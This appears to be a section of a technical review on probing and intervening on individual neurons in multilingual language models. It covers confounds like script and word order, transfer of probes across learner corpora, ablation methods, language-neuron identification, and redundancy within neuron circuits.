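Matched data hold the property constant and change the suspected confound, or the reverse. For example, romanizing text changes the script but keeps the words and their order. The researcher fits a single-unit or joint probe on the original text, then applies it to the romanized text with its weights unchanged. The predictions should barely change if the probe relies on word order, but if it relies on script, its predictions for Hindi should shift toward those for Latin-script languages.

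A change in the predictions after romanization does not prove that a unit detects script, because the model may also process romanized text less well. Verma and colleagues partly address this by showing that the unit sets remain largely separate in 8- and 9-billion-parameter models, which handle romanized text better. An unchanged prediction, however, is evidence that the unit does not detect only script.

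Without matched data, a researcher can shuffle the real labels within groups that share the confound. The chain-of-thought study does this within each position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by about 0.27 in AUC on average, so they were detecting more than position. A typology study can similarly shuffle the verb-position labels separately among Latin-script and non-Latin-script languages. In the example, only one language in each group differs from the rest in verb position, so only 64 arrangements are possible.

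### Covariates in the regression

A researcher can also add the confound to the single-unit regression as a second predictor:

ŷ = wx + vs + b

Here s is 1 for languages with a non-Latin script and 0 for the rest. We credit the unit only with the increase in R² over script alone. Suppose two neurons each have a single-unit R² of 0.56 for verb position. One is the script detector, and the other has a correlation of 0.5 with script. Adding script to the regression leaves R² at 0.56 for the first neuron but raises it to 0.75 for the second.

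Adding a column for script to a joint probe changes little, because with thousands of units the probe can usually reconstruct script from the activations. The researcher can instead compare the joint probe's held-out score with that of a script-only model, or subtract the script-only model's predictions from the target before fitting the joint probe. The script-only model must be fitted on the training languages only. If every verb-final language in the sample used a non-Latin script and no other language did, no regression could separate word order from script.

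Subtracting a known component from the quantity being predicted can greatly change the score. The log-probability of a token given the previous two is the sum of its log-probability given the previous one and a term for what the extra token adds. In Pythia-1B, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues could predict the whole sum with an R² of 0.76 but the extra term with only 0.18, so most of the first score came from the simpler statistic.

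Their probe for subject–verb agreement shows why a strong baseline matters. It predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural with about 93% accuracy, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. But looking up only the last word before the verb already gave 85%, probably because of how the sentences were chosen. Each has a noun of the opposite number between subject and verb, so a plural noun just before the verb suggests a singular subject.

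### Transfer to new sources

Matched data and covariates control only for confounds that someone has thought of, but testing on data from a new source can expose others. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained joint probes to predict how well language learners write, on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2 (*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*). They used seven embedding models and 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages. They scored the probes with a measure of agreement in which 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and large errors count more.

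| Test essays | Probes, average | Baseline using text, sentence and word length |
|---|---|---|
| From the same collections as the training essays | 0.587 | 0.446 |
| From a collection left out of training | 0.379 | 0.336 |

The probes' advantage over the simple baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Recognising which collection an essay came from would have been a useful shortcut for predicting its level, because 96% of the Italian essays were at level A2 or B1, while 76% of the essays in one English collection were at B2 or above. An ordinary random split keeps this shortcut in the test set, and a control task that assigns random labels to words wouldn't have revealed it.

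Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned features of the collections, not a general representation of proficiency. They have good evidence that the probes learned features of the collections. It is less certain that the probes learned no general representation, because the baseline also lost a quarter of its score, and the collections assigned levels in different ways, including by raters, exams and the course a student attended. Even a model with a perfectly general representation of proficiency would do worse on inconsistent labels.

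Single-unit probes need the same test, with the unit and slope fixed beforehand. They can be confounded even with only one slope, since a single neuron can detect a collection, a topic or a script. If the training sources vary enough, a joint probe can learn to subtract a confound using other units, which a single-unit probe doesn't have.

A single-unit probe can also fail on a new source because the neuron's activations have shifted, even if the neuron still separates the classes. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, so the probe's threshold is 0.5. If every activation is 0.6 higher in a new collection of texts, the probe classifies all the subjects as plural and its accuracy falls to 50%, but AUC within the new collection is still 1. If AUC also falls to 0.5, the neuron's relation to number was specific to the old texts.

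## Whether the model uses the units that score well

A neuron's activation can predict grammatical number on every new collection of texts and still have no influence on which verb the model produces. A probe reads the activation directly, but later layers receive only what the neuron adds to the residual stream, and their weights may give that contribution no effect. Information is *encoded* if a probe can read it, and *used* if changing it changes the model's output. Researchers test whether a model uses a unit by changing the unit's activation while the model is running.

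### Three ways to change an activation

Zero ablation sets the neuron's activation to 0. Mean replacement sets it to the neuron's average activation over all sentences or over a particular group, such as sentences in another language. Shifting moves the activation towards another class, for example by adding the difference between the neuron's averages on singulars and plurals.

Let m be the model's logit for "are" minus its logit for "is". If a researcher changes a neuron's activation from a to a′, a first-order estimate of the effect is

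change in m ≈ (a′ − a) · g

where g is the gradient, or how much m rises per unit of activation. The neuron's single-unit score depends on how a varies with number, and g plays no part in it. The table applies the formula to a plural sentence for three invented neurons without noise.

| Activation on singulars, plurals | g | Single-unit score | Zero ablation | Mean replacement | Shift to singular |
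|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5, 2.5 | 1 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.5, 5.5 | 1 | 1 | −5.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

The first neuron encodes number perfectly, but the model doesn't use it. The second carries no information about number but strongly affects the choice of verb, though this effect appears only under zero ablation. The third encodes number and the model uses it, but most of the effect of zero ablation comes from removing the activation of 4.5 that singular and plural sentences share. An activation of 0 is also far outside this neuron's normal range, so we may learn little about ordinary sentences from how the model responds to it.

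### Three rankings of the same coordinates

Earlier researchers had shown that models don't use everything they encode, but they had looked at whole representations. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, extended the argument to individual units. They compared three ways to rank the 768 residual-stream coordinates of multilingual BERT:

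- *Linear* uses the average absolute weight of each coordinate in a joint linear probe.
- *Gaussian* is the greedy search by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, which assumes normally distributed activations.
- *Probeless*, their own method, fits no probe. It takes the absolute difference between a coordinate's means for two labels, summed over all pairs of labels.

Probeless therefore scores each coordinate alone. With two labels, it is the difference of means.

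The first pitfall Antverg and Belinkov describe is confusing the quality of a ranking with the quality of the probe used to test it. Researchers had usually tested a ranking with the same probe that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov instead tested both the linear and the Gaussian classifier with all three rankings, their reverses, and a random order, for 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer.

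In almost half of the combinations, every ranking did better than the random order, which did better than every reversed ranking. In the others, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of coordinates. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier was more accurate with random or even reversed coordinates than the linear classifier was with the coordinates from its own ranking, and sometimes the linear classifier had this advantage over the Gaussian. The Gaussian classifier also had lower probe selectivity, so some of its accuracy probably came from memorising words. With small sets of coordinates, the linear classifier did better using the Gaussian ranking than using its own. The Probeless ranking usually did worse than the other two.

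The second pitfall is to assume that the model uses the coordinates from which a probe predicts best. To test this, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked coordinates in English, Spanish and French sentences and examined the words the model then predicted. They shifted each coordinate by a multiple of the difference between its two class means, decreasing from 8 for the top coordinate to 0 for the lowest. A shift succeeded if the predicted word kept its dictionary form but changed the target attribute, as when "makes" becomes "made" for tense.

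For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless coordinates caused errors in 49% of predictions, including 37% in which only the gender changed. Setting the same coordinates to zero caused errors in 1% of predictions and changed the gender in 0%. In most of the layer 2 tests, about 400 of the 768 coordinates could be set to zero without increasing errors. One reason may be that the researchers didn't mask any words, so the model's input included the word it had to predict, and the model had many ways to recover it.

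The table shows the percentage of successful shifts in layer 2 at the point where shifting more coordinates stopped helping, with the number of coordinates in brackets.

| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English number | 4% (70) | 2% (60) | 6% (90) |
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |

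In most tests on multilingual BERT, Probeless achieved more successful shifts than the other rankings, with fewer coordinates, but it also caused more errors of other kinds. Linear and Probeless performed about equally in a second multilingual model, XLM-R. Probeless did best in most tests on three models trained on a single language. Gaussian, which had done well with small sets of coordinates in the probing tests, was usually last.

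Antverg and Belinkov conclude that encoded and used information overlap but are not the same, and that Probeless is better at finding units that the model uses. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain because the intervention favours Probeless. It shifts each coordinate in proportion to the difference of means, which Probeless also ranks by, and applies the largest multiples to the top-ranked coordinates. For an attribute with two values, no other ranking can produce a larger total shift with the same number of coordinates. Probeless may therefore have had larger effects partly because it moved the activations further.

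The result also doesn't carry over directly to single-unit R², which can rank the same coordinates very differently from the difference of means.

### Agreement between methods

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* compared six ranking methods, including these three, and found that classifier accuracy is a poor way to choose between them. This measure favours rankings that come from classifiers similar to the one used for the test. On parts of speech in BERT, a linear classifier reached an accuracy of 0.95 with the 30 coordinates with the largest weights in a ridge probe, 0.92 with the top 30 from Probeless, and 0.81 with 30 random ones. With 100 coordinates, the figures were 0.98, 0.96 and 0.92.

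The study therefore measured how much each method's top coordinates overlapped with a combined ranking from all the methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, Probeless scored 0.53, a probe with mixed lasso and ridge penalties 0.51, the lasso 0.47, ridge 0.36 and Gaussian 0.17, while a random ranking scored 0.02. This order resembles the order from the interventions, with Probeless first and Gaussian last.

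However, agreement between methods doesn't show that the model uses a unit. All six methods rank units using only activations and labels, so none of them uses the gradient g. They would all give a high rank to the first neuron in the invented example, which encodes number perfectly but has no effect on the verb.

### Ablating language-specific neurons

Verma and colleagues followed their typological probes with interventions on MLP neurons, which they chose by whether LAPE still selected them after a change in the text, not by probe score. One experiment compared the effect of zeroing neurons selected for both normal and shuffled text with that of zeroing neurons selected only for normal text. The other compared neurons selected for both the original and romanized text with neurons selected only for the original, replacing their activations on Hindi text with averages from English text, and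 vice versa.

Each ratio in the table is the perplexity after the intervention divided by the perplexity before it, for Llama-3.2-1B on 100 sentences per language. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and lower is better. The controls use the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Intervention | Language | Neurons selected for | Ratio | Random control |
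|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | English | Normal and shuffled text | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| Zero ablation | English | Normal text only | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Zero ablation | Hindi | Normal and shuffled text | 2.79 | 1.06 |
| Zero ablation | Hindi | Normal text only | 1.08 | 0.95 |
| Mean replacement | English | Original and romanized text | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Mean replacement | English | Original text only | 1.50 | 0.96 |
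| Mean replacement | Hindi | Original and romanized text | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Mean replacement | Hindi | Original text only | 0.31 | 0.97 |

The model had often switched from Hindi to fluent English, so the ratio of 0.31 does not show that its Hindi improved. In Llama-3-8B, the same intervention raised perplexity to 7.74 times its original value. Zero-ablating the neurons selected for both normal and shuffled text made the smaller model mix Devanagari and Latin letters within single Hindi words.

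Verma and colleagues conclude in the main text that the most important neurons are those that stay stable when script or word order changes. The shuffling results for Llama-3.2-1B fit this, but the romanization results suggest the opposite, because replacing the script-specific neurons had by far the larger effect. They acknowledge this in the appendix, where they describe the script-related neurons as the most causally important. In Llama-3-8B, even the shuffling result holds only for some languages. Ablating the stable neurons multiplied perplexity by 4.35 in Hindi and 1.24 in Chinese, but lowered it slightly in English and French.

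The random controls are another weakness. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing random neurons multiplied perplexity by factors ranging from 0.15 to 3.15. The reported p-values, many below 10⁻²⁰, come from comparing the effects of zeroing the selected neurons and zeroing random ones on the same 100 sentences. They show that the effects differed on those sentences, but testing whether the selected neurons differ from random sets in general would require many random sets.

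These experiments don't test whether the model uses high-scoring neurons. The neurons selected for both the original and romanized text had the highest typological scores, but replacing them changed perplexity by only about 5% in Llama-3.2-1B. This suggests that neurons can have high typological scores but little influence on the output. However, the sets of neurons also differ in other ways, and perplexity measures general damage, not errors in word order or sound patterns. A direct test would change the activations of high-scoring and low-scoring neurons from the same layers by equal amounts and count errors in the typological property itself.

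### Language neurons that LAPE misses

Two other studies question whether LAPE finds the neurons that matter for a language. *CRANE* (2026) counts neurons as language-specific only if intervening on them as a set disproportionately hurts the model's performance in the target language. According to *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026), *CRANE* intervened on neurons chosen by LAPE and found specificity scores near zero.

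*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation. LAPE counts how often an activation is above zero, so it ignores differences among negative values. The study instead compares the full distributions of a neuron's activations in different languages and selects neurons whose distribution for one language, or a small group of languages, overlaps little with the rest. Depending on the model, 63% to 72% of the English neurons it found had a negative average activation in English text. A single-unit regression would detect such neurons because it uses the size of the activation as well as the sign.

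In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers replaced the activations of each language's neurons with their averages over the other languages. This had no measurable effect on English text when LAPE chose the English neurons, but it raised the average negative log-probability per token by 1.47 on Wikipedia when the new method chose them. Across seven languages, replacing the activations of the new method's neurons did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language as replacing those of LAPE's.

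The study also controlled for the size of the change to each neuron, which the comparison of Probeless with the other rankings did not. The new method picks neurons whose activations differ greatly between languages, so replacing those activations with averages changes them a lot. The researchers therefore shifted the activations of random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. The damage to the target language averaged 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons, so the size of the change doesn't explain the effect.

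However, when the researchers set the 61 English neurons from LAPE to their English averages and also suppressed the neurons for the prompt's language, the model switched to English in 97% of cases on average. Part of this effect may come from the suppression. Still, a set of neurons can help to produce English without being necessary for it, and ablation would only detect whether they are necessary.

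### When removing a unit changes nothing

Suppose three neurons each add 1 to a total when the subject is plural, and the model chooses "are" whenever the total is at least 1. Each neuron has a perfect single-unit score for number, but the model switches from "are" to "is" only if all three are ablated. Someone who ablated the neurons one at a time would see no change and conclude that the model uses none of them.

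In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found a real group that behaves much like this. They searched ten million prompts for communities, which are groups of MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly influence the same predictions. One community consists of six neurons in six layers that promote words starting with a vowel after "an".

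To see how the six neurons work together, the researchers first removed all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except a few that affect all kinds of predictions. They then tried every subset of the six. The table shows the average KL divergence, which measures how much the predicted probabilities differ from the original ones and is 0 if they are the same. A is the strongest neuron, and B and C are two of the others.

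| Neurons kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except A and B | 0.65 |
| All except A, B and C | 2.20 |
| Only A | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Neuron A produces most of its group's effect when it is the only one left, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

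Redundancy can also extend well beyond a small group of units. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) examined a unit that separates function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating its output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats. The researchers then removed the whole direction that carries this distinction from the layer's output, which affects every unit that contributes to it. This harmed the predictions 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same length. The model evidently uses the distinction but doesn't depend on that unit for it.

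If ablating a single unit has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the model ignores the unit, because other units may carry the same information. High single-unit scores make this redundancy more likely, since units that predict the same property well must be correlated with each other.

### When an effect has nothing to do with the property

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows that the opposite inference can also fail. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons, largely by how much zeroing each one affected the answer. Zeroing all 12 reduced the model's preference for the correct option by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the same neurons also had similar effects on rephrased and new questions.

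But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the model's preference hardly changed. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically deviated from their average by only 0.12, so they were nearly the same for every question. Like the second neuron in the invented example, these neurons provide a constant signal that the model needs, but there is no evidence that they carry information about any particular capital. A random control can't detect this because it tests whether these neurons matter more than others, not what they represent.

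A second experiment used questions that took two steps, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France and then from France to Paris. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step alone into the two-step question. Across three models, the answer then began with the intermediate result, such as "France", for 26 of 32 questions. Copying random neurons never had this effect. This is better evidence that the neurons carry relevant content. But copying activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the model's preference for the correct answer over the intermediate one, so part of the effect was general disruption.

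Many of these groups were larger than necessary. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group reversed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it on their own. Interventions can therefore leave it unclear where the information is located, as probing does when a small subset of neurons is sufficient.

An intervention also needs to be tested on tasks that it should not affect. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, built circuits for six tasks in five models, once from whole attention heads and MLP blocks and once from single MLP neurons. They ablated each task's circuit and compared the loss of accuracy on that task with the average loss from ablating the other five circuits. For heads and blocks, the difference was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how they chose the circuit.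 Ablating most of these circuits reduced accuracy more than ablating random components of the same kind, but it reduced accuracy on unrelated tasks about as much as on the circuit's own task.

For neurons, the difference was 29.4 or 26.8 points, so the neuron circuits were much more specific. They were also much less consistent, since the neurons that appeared in the circuits of at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example. Arora and colleagues found their neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement using four fixed sentence templates, and more varied sentences might share far fewer neurons. So a neuron that scores well for grammatical number across a large collection of text could affect the verb in some sentences and have no effect in most others.
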